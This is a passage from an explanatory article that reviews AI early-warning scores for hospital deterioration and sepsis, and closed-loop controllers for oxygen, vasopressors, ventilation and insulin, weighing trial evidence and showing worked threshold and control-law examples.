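where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients harmed under the old and new settings. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients have a serious event under the old settings. Detecting a doubling to 10 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 patients in each group. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 takes about 86,000. The two Stanford units compared emergencies over a year before and a year after the change, and at the rate seen in the study they would treat roughly 6,500 patients a year. They could probably have noticed a doubling, but they would need about 13 years under each setting to notice a rise of a fifth.

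## AI warnings that call clinicians to a patient

Wider limits, delays and filters make monitors sound less often, but they don't help a patient who gets worse slowly without any reading crossing a limit. Many patients on general wards have no continuous monitor. For them, a hospital can use an early-warning score, which software computes from the patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to get worse in the coming hours. If the score is high enough, the software can notify a *rapid response team*, a small group with critical care skills that goes to patients outside intensive care.

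### From a score to a call

The Epic Deterioration Index comes with the electronic health records that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, calls it the most frequently used of the automated warning systems. It uses a form of logistic regression, which weights each input and adds up the results, to estimate the risk that a patient will need a rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, or die.

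RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses a modified version. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software takes 31 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Frequent recalculation helps only if the data are recent. If a nurse last recorded the patient's breathing rate at 8:00, the score at 11:45 still uses that measurement.

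A score below 30 is green, 30 to 59 is yellow, and 60 or more is red. A red score triggers a message to the rapid response team's phones. The message gives the main reason for the alert, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

The software holds the message back if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Duke University's hospitals use a simpler rule. Their software updates its prediction every 20 minutes and pages staff when the risk passes a threshold, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The software then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. This limits repeat calls, but if nobody acts on the first page, the patient can get worse for six hours without another.

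Staff also need to know what to do when they are called to a patient. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that British hospitals must have a policy for escalating care based on the score. RWJBarnabas's guidelines describe AI tools as an aid to physicians, not a replacement, which leaves the team to decide whether the patient needs anything.

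The accuracy of the index becomes harder to measure once its scores trigger calls to clinicians. One of the events it predicts is a visit from the rapid response team, and a red score now causes such visits. If the hospital counted each visit as a correct prediction, the index would look more accurate as soon as the notifications were switched on. Deaths and cardiac arrests are a fairer test, but when a call prevents one, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

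### Where to set the threshold

As with a monitor's alarm limits, moving the threshold trades missed patients against needless calls. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ward patients are going to deteriorate, and the hospital can choose between three thresholds for the same score. The figures are invented but realistic:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | Needless calls | Share of calls that are right |
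|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 80% | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| Middle | 60% | 92% | 30 | 20 | 76 | 28% |
| High | 40% | 98% | 20 | 30 | 19 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 10 more patients but adds 57 needless calls, about 6 for each extra patient. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 10 but adds 114 needless calls, about 11 for each. Each further patient found brings more needless calls because the people added at lower thresholds are mostly well.

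Whether 11 needless calls are too many depends on who answers them. If a visit takes half an hour, the team would spend 95 hours on patients who did not need it at the low threshold, compared with under 10 hours at the high one. Glancing at a chart takes much less time, so a hospital could set a lower threshold for warnings that require only a glance. Some hospitals have nurses at a remote site review high scores first and contact the team only about patients who seem to need it.

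A lower threshold also gives earlier warning, since a rising score passes 50 before it passes 60. But the team may then arrive to find a patient who looks well and has nothing obvious to treat.

### Sepsis alerts

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had already shown hospitals how badly such warnings can work. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a 2020 article for nurse leaders, describes nurses growing tired of alerts that interrupt their work for patients who clearly aren't at risk.

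*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model, a separate product from the Deterioration Index, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis developed in 843 of the flagged stays, about 12%, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases.

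Even that overstates how useful the alerts would have been, because clinicians had often noticed the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the cases that the model found involved a patient who had not received timely antibiotics. A clinician who investigated every flagged stay would have found one such patient for every 38 stays.

TREWS, a sepsis warning system used at five hospitals, asked clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and other prescribers evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, a much better response than most alerts get. In a companion study the same year, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

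The comparison is weaker evidence of the alert's effect than it seems, because every patient had an alert and the groups differed in how quickly a clinician agreed with it. Clinicians probably agree fastest when the sepsis is obvious or when they have time, and either would help the patient even without the software.

The strongest later evidence is for a much simpler tool, an alert based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) tested the alert in a stepped-wedge trial, in which 45 wards in Saudi Arabia switched it on at different times in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. NEJM Journal Watch notes that results for warning systems based on vital signs and similar measurements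 have been mixed overall, which makes the contrast with Michigan's poor result less surprising.

### The Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

The largest recent test of a direct call to a response team is the RWJBarnabas study, which Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. The researchers compared patients who scored 60 or more before the system went live with those who scored that high afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

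The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82, which is an 18% reduction in the odds of death. Pennic describes this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but the reduction in risk is smaller. The original risk of 23.1% is equivalent to odds of 0.30. Multiplying by 0.82 gives odds of 0.246, or a risk of about 19.8%. The adjusted fall is roughly 3.3 percentage points, or 14% of the original risk. The rest of the 4.5-point drop seems to reflect differences between the patients treated before and after.

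That would still be a very large benefit, and the team's visits alone are unlikely to explain it. For every 1,000 high-risk stays, 122 more had an activation and about 33 fewer ended in death. If the extra activations accounted for all of the benefit, roughly one in four of them would have saved a life. More likely, some of the benefit came from ward staff who acted on the score themselves, or from something other than the score. Rutgers Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications.

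Even with automatic notification, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no activation, so the team evidently does not have to come when it is notified of a red score. Some patients without an activation were probably receiving comfort care, and the team may have decided from the charts of others that a visit was unnecessary.

#### What the patients just below the threshold add

Bonnici and colleagues warn that other events happening at the same time may strongly distort before-and-after studies of warning scores. Such events could have affected the results at RWJBarnabas, because the group also introduced a sepsis alert and began a review process to learn from patient deaths, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* from AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders.

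Nahass and colleagues therefore also examined patients whose scores reached 55 to 59, who were nearly as ill but did not trigger the notification. Their adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, practically no change. If better staffing or a milder flu season had reduced deaths across the hospitals, these patients should have benefited too. The result makes a general improvement a much less likely explanation and suggests that the team's new calls did not draw care away from patients just below the threshold.

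It doesn't rule out changes that mainly affected the sickest patients. A sepsis alert could be one, since sepsis pushes many scores well above 60. Another would be more dying patients going home or to a hospice, which would reduce deaths in hospital even if no one lived longer.

The mix of patients in the red group may also have changed. If nurses recorded vital signs more often once they knew that the score mattered, the software would have caught more brief peaks. Some fairly well patients whose highest recorded score would previously have been 57 would then have crossed 60 and joined the red group, lowering its death rate without saving anyone. Adjusting for severity of illness should remove some of this effect, but only as far as the recorded data capture that severity.

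Random assignment would have dealt with most of these problems. RWJBarnabas refined the system at one hospital before extending it to the other ten, so it could have randomized the order in which they received it, as in the Saudi trial. Xi (2026) rightly reports an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, but Pennic overstates the result by saying that the study "proved" the benefit.

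#### The same index with a different recipient

At Stanford, the alerts went to the ward's own nurses and physicians, who had an agreed procedure for handling them together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients there in 2021 and 2022. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it applies only to patients near the threshold.

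The alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. Fewer arrests would be good, but fewer calls might mean either that the ward team had treated the problem early or just that it was now managing the patient without outside help. At RWJBarnabas more calls were the intended result, so a call counted as a good outcome there and a bad one in this study.

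A smaller study of 2,740 patients on four units at Mount Sinai in New York compared alerts that reached staff with alerts that the software created but did not send. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports fewer deaths within 30 days where staff received the alerts. Keeping the unsent alerts helps because it identifies comparable patients with the same score at the same time. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the units could still account for the result.

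### CONCERN: a coloured icon and no interruption

The CONCERN system puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors already use. It sends no messages. Clicking the icon opens a page that shows the factors behind the score and how the score changed over 72 hours.

CONCERN also uses unusual inputs. Nurses often sense that something is wrong before the vital signs change, and check the patient more. CONCERN looks for this behaviour in the record. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) lists the inputs as how often nurses record vital signs and add comments to them, which as-needed drugs they give, which drugs they withhold, and how often they write notes and what the notes contain. The software uses logistic regression to combine the past 12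 hours of these data into a score. The developers chose this over a more complex model partly because clinicians wanted to understand the score.

The developers also planned the number of warnings, using past data to set thresholds that would make 2–3% of patients red and 20–25% yellow. A 30-bed unit would then have about one red icon at a time, often none, and six or seven yellow ones. The drawback is that the colours reflect a patient's rank among other patients as much as the danger they are in. On a ward with unusually sick patients, thresholds chosen for the average ward could turn far more patients red than planned. If the developers reset the thresholds to keep the percentages, sick patients could be left yellow.

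#### The randomised trial

The trial assigned 74 whole hospital units in two US health systems either to show the icon or to continue with usual care. It covered 60,893 hospital stays, according to Peter Liu's summary of the 2025 paper for JournalFeed. On units with the icon, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), meaning that at any point in the stay, a patient's risk of dying was about 36% lower on units with the icon.

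The CONCERN trial is the best evidence so far that a machine-learning warning can save lives, because random assignment rules out most of the other possible explanations for the RWJBarnabas result. The two results don't show that CONCERN works twice as well as the RWJBarnabas system, because one study followed everyone admitted to ordinary units, of whom fewer than 1 in 100 died, and the other followed only patients who were already in serious danger.

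Publicity about the trial is less reliable than the trial itself. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents detection "nearly two days earlier" as a finding of the trial, but that figure, 42 hours, came from historical records and was already in the 2021 protocol. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, reports that 12% more patients left hospital alive, which is impossible because 99% of patients in usual care survived. The figure may describe how quickly patients went home.

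The accounts also differ on sepsis. Columbia reports a 7.5% lower risk, while Liu reports a hazard ratio of 0.96, which would be a 4% reduction. Liu's confidence interval, 0.86 to 0.99, is centred on about 0.92, so the 7.5% is probably right and the 0.96 an error. Either reduction is too small to explain most of the fall in deaths.

Earlier intensive care is a more likely explanation for the fall in deaths. Patients on units with the icon had a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Casey describes this as timely escalation, which is plausible given that deaths fell. But the protocol had listed unplanned transfers among the harms that CONCERN was supposed to reduce, so they were interpreted favourably only after the result was known. Liu advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

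In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not part of the trial, says that charting habits vary between hospitals, units and individual nurses. A nurse on a hectic shift may take vital signs on time but enter them much later, so the score could stay low just when nurses are too busy to watch their patients closely. Nurses might also learn to chart more to turn an icon yellow, which Gleason thinks could be good because it would let them show their worry.

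### A silent display that changed nothing

Another randomised trial of a silent display, reported in 2026 by Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe, Clark and their co-workers, took place on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The software used continuous heart and breathing data to show how each patient's risk was changing. Staff received training but did not have to respond to the display. Across 10,422 hospital visits, it made no difference to the main outcome, which combined death, cardiac arrest and emergency intubation, surgery or transfer to intensive care.

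The display did carry information, since patients whose risk score spiked stayed in hospital for 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 for the rest. Staff may have seen the spikes and not known what to do about them, or they may already have known that these patients were ill.

The trial may also have missed a benefit. Clinicians moved 11% of the patients into or out of beds with the display, and tended to move sicker patients into those beds. The researchers had to exclude these patients' data from the time of the move, which undermined the random assignment. The moves suggest that clinicians thought the display was worth having.

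Spaeder, Lee and colleagues observed fewer cardiac arrests after a children's intensive care unit at the same university introduced a similar display, but the decrease was not statistically significant (*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*).

### Who has to respond

The designs differ in whom they interrupt and in what that person then has to do:

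| System | Who gets interrupted | How often | Required response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index, RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | At a red score, with six-hour pauses after some alerts | Judge whether the patient needs help | Fewer deaths, before-and-after study |
| Deterioration Index, Stanford | Ward nurses and physicians | When the score passes a threshold | Follow a shared procedure | Fewer escalations near the threshold |
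| TREWS | Prescribers, who must answer | Once per alert | Confirm or dismiss | Fewer deaths when confirmed quickly |
| CONCERN | Nobody | Never; the icon updates hourly | None | Fewer deaths, randomised trial |
| Virginia display | Nobody | Never | None | No change, randomised trial |

The results do not show whether interrupting clinicians is better than staying silent. CONCERN and the Virginia display are both silent and require no response, but only CONCERN reduced deaths. One possible reason is that CONCERN gave doctors new information, that a nurse was worried, whereas staff on a heart ward already watch heart rhythms all day. The flaws in the Virginia trial could also explain the difference. To settle the question, a hospital would have to use the same score on every ward and randomly choose which wards also get a call.

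Intensive care transfers are a poor measure of whether these warnings help patients, because they are easier to reinterpret than deaths. Transfers rose with CONCERN and did not change significantly at RWJBarnabas, while the Stanford study counted them as a harm. Each team presented its result as good news.

The RWJBarnabas arrangement sends the message to the rapid response team, so ward nurses who already have a heavy alarm load hear no extra alarm. But because one team covers many wards, a threshold that produces a tolerable number of calls from each ward can still overwhelm the team.

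A silent icon doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can stay red for hours without anyone looking, and the hospital would find it hard to establish afterwards whose job it was to look. A page goes to a particular person, and a system like TREWS also records that person's answer. As with a bedside alarm, though, the answer doesn't show that anyone went to the patient.

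## How closed-loop controllers adjust treatment

A closed-loop controller changes the treatment itself, whereas an early-warning score can only prompt staff to check the patient. Some controllers make changes every few seconds, and the nurse sees them afterwards if she looks. The controller's safety depends on how its software calculates each change and on the limits that engineers and clinicians set.

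### The parts of the loop

Suppose the ventilator now adjusts its own oxygen for the patient with the severe infection. The finger clip is the *sensor*. The *control algorithm* is the software that compares the clip's reading with a target and calculates a new oxygen setting. The *actuator* is the blender that mixes oxygen into the air the patient breathes. The patient completes the loop, because the new mixture changes the blood oxygen that the clip measures. Anything else that shifts the reading, such as mucus in the airway, a change of position or another drug, is a *disturbance*.

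Closed-loop controllers often rely on an indirect measurement of the variable they are meant to control. For example, a pulse oximeter clip estimates the oxygen saturation of arterial blood through the skin. FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough for a controller. Unlike a nurse, the algorithm cannot look at the patient when a reading is doubtful.

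Two controllers on one patient can also interfere with each other. The FDA gives the example of one loop that controls depth of anaesthesia with a sedating drug and another that controls blood pressure with a vasopressor. Anaesthetics tend to lower blood pressure, so the second loop may give a vasopressor to counter a side effect of the sedative, even when both loops are working as designed.

### A control law in numbers

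A simple control law adds two corrections to the starting setting:

Oxygen setting = starting setting + *a* × (current error) + *b* × (sum of errors so far)

The error is the target minus the reading, and *a* and *b* are fixed multipliers that the engineer chooses. This is a PID controller without its third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

In this invented example, the target saturation is 94%, the patient is breathing 40% oxygen, and a plug of mucus cuts the saturation to 88%. The controller checks once a minute, and *a* and *b* are both 1. Every 2 extra percentage points of oxygen eventually raise the saturation by 1 point, and each minute the saturation moves half the remaining distance to the level where it will settle. A real patient's response is less regular.

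| Minute | Saturation | Error | Sum of errors | New oxygen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6 | 6 | 40 + 6 + 6 = 52% |
| 1 | 91% | 3 | 9 | 40 + 3 + 9 = 52% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 1.5 | 10.5 | 40 + 1.5 + 10.5 = 52% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 0.75 | 11.25 | 40 + 0.75 + 11.25 = 52% |

The current error provides half of the correction at first, then shrinks as the patient recovers. The accumulated sum gradually replaces it and keeps the oxygen at 52% once the error reaches zero. Without the sum, the patient's saturation would settle at 90% instead of returning to 94%, because an error of 4 produces just enough extra oxygen to hold it there.

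Some real controllers don't use the sum. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* describes one for phenylephrine, a vasopressor. The controller infuses 30 millilitres an hour when the blood pressure is on target, adds 3 for every 1% the pressure is too low, and subtracts 3 for every 1% it is too high, keeping the rate between 0 and 60. A patient who needs 45 millilitres an hour would therefore stay 5% below the target.

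The earliest controller in the review was even cruder. It ran phenylephrine at a fixed rate whenever blood pressure was below baseline and stopped it when the pressure was above. This kept 94.6% of measurements within 20% of the target, but the pressure fluctuated around the target. Staff had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the cuff.

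### When the reading is late or wrong

The same oxygen controller behaves much worse if each reading is two minutes old:

| Minute | True saturation | Reading in use | Oxygen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 94% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 64% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 94% | 61% |
| 8 | 97% | 98.5% | 49% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 97% | 43% |
| 12 | 90.6% | 92.5% | 48% |

At minute 4 the patient has recovered, but the controller is still responding to the old reading of 88% and raises the oxygen to 64%. The saturation overshoots, the controller cuts the oxygen too far, and the saturation drops again. These swings slowly shrink. With a delay of three minutes they would grow until the oxygen reached its upper or lower limit. Halving *a* and *b* would reduce the swings, but the patient would recover more slowly.

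The problem is worse in patients who respond more strongly than the engineer expected. If each extra point of oxygen raised this patient's saturation by a full point, a one-minute delay would be enough to keep the saturation swinging between 88% and 100% indefinitely.

Delays of this size occur in practice. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* gives a total delay of 2 to 4 minutes for blood pressure controllers that rely on an arm cuff, and 10 to 30 seconds for those with a pressure line in an artery. The shorter figure is hard to accept as a total, because the review also reports that a change in the infusion of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, takes 3 to 5 minutes to affect the pressure. A better sensor shortens only the part of the delay before the drug leaves the pump.

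A consistent error in the reading causes harm that is harder to notice. If the clip reads 3 points too high, the controller settles at a point where the screen shows 94% but the patient's actual oxygen saturation is 91%. No alarm sounds, because the controller has kept the displayed reading within the alarm limits.

A brief false reading can affect treatment after the reading is corrected. Suppose the patient is stable at 94% on 52% oxygen when the clip slips and reads 70% for two checks. The error jumps to 24, and the oxygen goes to 100%. By the second check, the running sum of errors has grown from 12 to 60. After the nurse replaces the clip, the reading cannot exceed 100%, so the sum shrinks by at most 6 a minute. At the fifth good reading, the patient is still getting 64% oxygen. Engineers call this windup, and the usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the actuator is at its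 limit. With that remedy, the oxygen would fall to 64% at the first good reading.

The controller could also reject readings that change implausibly fast, but a strict filter would discard real readings from a patient whose oxygen is collapsing. Using the last good value instead is reasonable for a very short gap but dangerous for a long one, since the patient may have changed completely in the meantime. The signal from a finger cuff that measures blood pressure can fade during vasopressor treatment, because these drugs tighten blood vessels, including those in the finger.

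### What the clinician still decides

Someone still has to decide whether a patient should be on automatic control, what the target is, and how much the device may adjust treatment to reach it. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary of a trial of automated ventilation, shows why the choice of target matters. The ventilator had preset ranges for oxygen saturation, which clinicians could override at any time. The usual range was 92–96%, but it was 88–94% for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, and 95–99% for brain injury.

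A controller can reliably hold a patient at the wrong target. If a clinician left the lung-injury preset on for a patient with a brain injury, the ventilator would keep the patient's oxygen saturation below the range meant for that patient, but would still record a high percentage of time within the preset's range.

The same ventilator adjusted the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen concentration, and, in some presets, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. For patients with brain injury or long-standing high carbon dioxide, staff set that pressure by hand. The ventilator could also reduce its support and test whether the patient was ready to breathe unaided, but the treating clinician decided when to remove the breathing tube.

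Some devices set treatment targets themselves, and the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether their automatic system sets any. Who sets the target affects oversight more than how often the device adjusts treatment. A nurse who chose a target of 94% can tell when the device is failing to reach it, but she can't judge the device this way if it may change the target.

### Limits around the algorithm

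The FDA recommends setting conditions for starting, so that the algorithm has enough information about the patient before it changes anything. For the ventilator, these could include a reliable oxygen reading and the patient's height, which it uses to estimate a suitable breath size. ACTiVE excluded patients whose oximeter readings would be unreliable, such as those with carbon monoxide poisoning.

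Once the controller is running, fixed limits restrict what it can deliver. A device that mixes anaesthetic gases should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air, and a pump can keep to the maximum rate on the drug's label. Manufacturers can also limit how fast the dose changes. If the oxygen could rise by only 5 percentage points a minute, the slipped clip would have raised it from 52% to 62% in two checks, not to 100%. But with the same limit, the controller would take three minutes to make the change that it made at once for a real mucus plug.

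For slow-acting drugs, the controller has to account for the doses it has already given. Suppose a person with diabetes needs 2 units of insulin to reach the target glucose level, and the insulin does little in the first half hour. A controller that relied only on a glucose reading every five minutes would find the level still high and order another 2 units each time. After half an hour it would have given 14 units, seven times what the person needed. A safe controller subtracts the insulin that has yet to act from each new dose it calculates, so it would order nothing after the first 2 units.

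The controller also has to count treatment given manually. If a nurse takes over and gives some of the drug, FDA wants the device to prompt her to enter what she gave before it resumes automatic control. The device also needs a fallback mode for faults.

A closed-loop controller should log its readings, doses and settings, each change of mode and each clinician intervention. Without this log, investigators could not tell whether a patient received too much oxygen because of a faulty sensor, a badly tuned algorithm or the wrong target.

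#### The standard and the FDA guidance

Many of these recommendations follow IEC 60601-1-10, which covers how manufacturers develop closed-loop controllers and is a companion to the alarm standard. The current edition is 1.2, from 2020. According to FDA, it covers the hazards to consider, the analysis of disturbances, fallback modes, logging and instructions for users. It also lists performance measures, including how quickly the controlled variable responds, how far it overshoots, how long it takes to settle and how far from the target it remains. Manufacturers specify these for their own device. In the example above, the controller without a delay settles within 1 point of the target in three minutes. With the two-minute delay, it overshoots by 4.5 points and has still not settled after twelve minutes.

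FDA wrote its non-binding 2023 guidance to help companies design closed-loop devices and apply to sell them in the United States. It covers pumps, ventilators, dialysis machines, stimulators and other devices. It does not say which regulatory class a device belongs to or give specific advice on clinical trials, and FDA advises companies to ask the agency about those.

It does give detailed advice on testing with a simulated patient. A company can run thousands of virtual patients through faults that would be unethical to create in real ones, or connect the actual device to a simulation so that the test includes hardware delays. Engineers should generally test the controller on a different model from the one they used to tune it. For example, the multipliers in the oxygen controller above suit its imaginary patient so well that a test on the same patient would reveal hardly any problems.

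### Trials of ventilation and oxygen

In trials, closed-loop control has usually increased the time patients spend in the target range, which shows that the controller works. It has usually done much less to improve survival or reduce complications, which show whether better control helps the patient.

The ACTiVE trial tested automated closed-loop ventilation in critically ill adults at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results for 1,201 patients. Within an hour of the start of ventilation, researchers randomly assigned them to automated ventilation or to settings that staff adjusted under a protocol. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with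 automation and 16.3 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Deaths within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without. Automated ventilation kept patients within better settings for more of the time, but The Bottom Line notes that only 13% of patients had enough data for this comparison. Severe low oxygen occurred in 16.0% of patients with automation and 21.1% without. Rescue treatment, mostly turning patients onto their front, was needed for 14.4% with automation and 20.3% without. Neither difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

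The trial makes a large harm from automated ventilation unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The confidence interval for the risk of death runs from 14% lower to 25% higher with automation, and survivors spent slightly longer on the ventilator with it, 3.3 days compared with 2.6. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation, which seems too strong given these results.

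The comparison group's care was unusually good, so it was hard to improve on. Staff checked at least three times a day whether each patient could come off the ventilator. Automation might help more in hospitals with fewer specialists, as The Bottom Line suggests, but those hospitals would also have fewer people to supervise it. The more likely benefit is less work for staff, and later trials will have to measure that.

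Results are similar for very premature babies. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites studies in which staff who adjusted the oxygen by hand kept these babies within the target range for only 16–64% of the time. It also cites an analysis of 13 trials with 343 patients in which automatic control did better. The speed of the algorithm may matter. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* describes a trial in which babies spent 68% of the time in range with a faster algorithm and 58% with manual control.

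In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks, in 32 units in four countries, to automatic or manual oxygen control. Death or at least one of three serious complications, affecting the bowel, lungs or eyes, occurred in 39% of infants with automatic control and 41% with manual control. In each group, 9% died.

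The trial stopped early because too few families joined. Its result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 24% higher odds of a bad outcome, so a modest benefit is still possible. Franz and colleagues think long-term use to reduce staff workload is probably safe, but they report four serious software incidents. None appeared to harm a baby, and the researchers recommend testing these algorithms before routine use.

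### Blood pressure and anaesthesia

Under manual control, patients on norepinephrine are outside their target blood pressure range about half the time, and clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall. In *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) combined the randomised trials of automatic control in adults and found that it increased the time in the target range by 34 percentage points and cut the time with low pressure by 18.

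These very large effects come from very small trials. The six trials in the review had 215 patients in total, and several monitored each patient for only two to four hours. Three reported major complications. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues estimated that the relative risk of complications in a future trial could be anywhere from 0 to about 1,607, so the trials provide almost no evidence about complications. Only one trial, published in 2008 with 39 patients, involved septic shock, the condition closest to that of the patient with the severe infection. It studied how to wean patients off norepinephrine rather than how to keep them stable on it.

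Larger trials may not find fewer complications, because the usual blood pressure targets may matter less than doctors have assumed. Two trials from 2025 compared targets during surgery, though neither tested a controller. *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025) reports that disability scores six months after surgery averaged 17.7 with targets based on each patient's risk and 18.2 with standard care, which is practically no difference. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that individual targets did not reduce complications in the other trial. If changing the target makes no difference to patients, keeping blood pressure closer to it may not help much either. This argument is weaker for septic shock, where blood pressure can fall much further than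 it usually does in surgery.

No instrument measures unconsciousness directly, so controllers for anaesthesia estimate it from the brain's electrical activity. Muscle relaxants, movement and the electric tools surgeons use to stop bleeding can all distort this estimate. A controller could therefore hold the estimate in range while the patient was more or less deeply asleep than it indicated, and a trial that reported only time in range would miss this failure, the one that matters most. The registered trial of reinforcement learning that Rokach describes aims to keep patients within a set sedation window throughout. Measuring breathing problems, awareness during the operation and recovery afterwards would better test whether the program can replace an anaesthetist's dosing decisions.

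### Insulin

Automatic insulin delivery has the most trials of any closed-loop treatment, and it shows most clearly that more time in the target glucose range may not mean fewer complications. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and a pump delivers the insulin. In a *hybrid* system, the user still enters meals.

The simplest version can only suspend insulin, which it does when the software predicts that glucose will soon be too low. It cannot correct high glucose, so it should reduce lows without doing much for time in range. Washington State University's *New Tech for Managing Type 1 Diabetes is Effective for Older Adults* reports a trial that fits this well, in which 78 adults aged 65 and over used each of three systems for 12 weeks. Time in range was 66% with an ordinary pump and sensor, 67% with suspension and 74% with a hybrid closed loop. Both automatic systems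 reduced low glucose. Severe episodes affected 4% of participants with the ordinary pump and 1–2% with the automatic systems, but that is a difference between about three people and one or two.

Full automatic control also did better than suspension in *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (2026). In Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues' *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), time in range rose from 48% to 64% over 13 weeks with automatic delivery, while the comparison group hardly changed. The device manufacturers funded both trials. In *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy*, pregnant women with type 1 diabetes gained 12.5 percentage points in time in range.

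The best recent hospital evidence comes from the AIDING trial on general wards. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports that patients' glucose was in range 67.7% of the time with automated insulin delivery and 40.8% with several daily injections, a difference of about six and a half hours a day. Low glucose was about equally common in both groups. The trial was too small and too short to detect most complications. It enrolled 130 people, according to ClinicalTrialsFind's *Automated Insulin Delivery for Inpatients With Dysglycemia (AIDING) Randomized Controlled Trial*, and its analysis plan of the same title limited follow-up to 10 days.

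Part of the gain in AIDING may also have come from differences in who chose the insulin regimens. The study team chose them for the automatic group, while the patients' usual doctors and hospital diabetes specialists chose them for the others. But in *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals*, Liarakos, Wilmot and colleagues combined five other ward trials and found a gain of 24.6 percentage points. They could not combine the three intensive care trials, which had 142 patients in total, and they found little information on clinical outcomes for either wards or intensive care.

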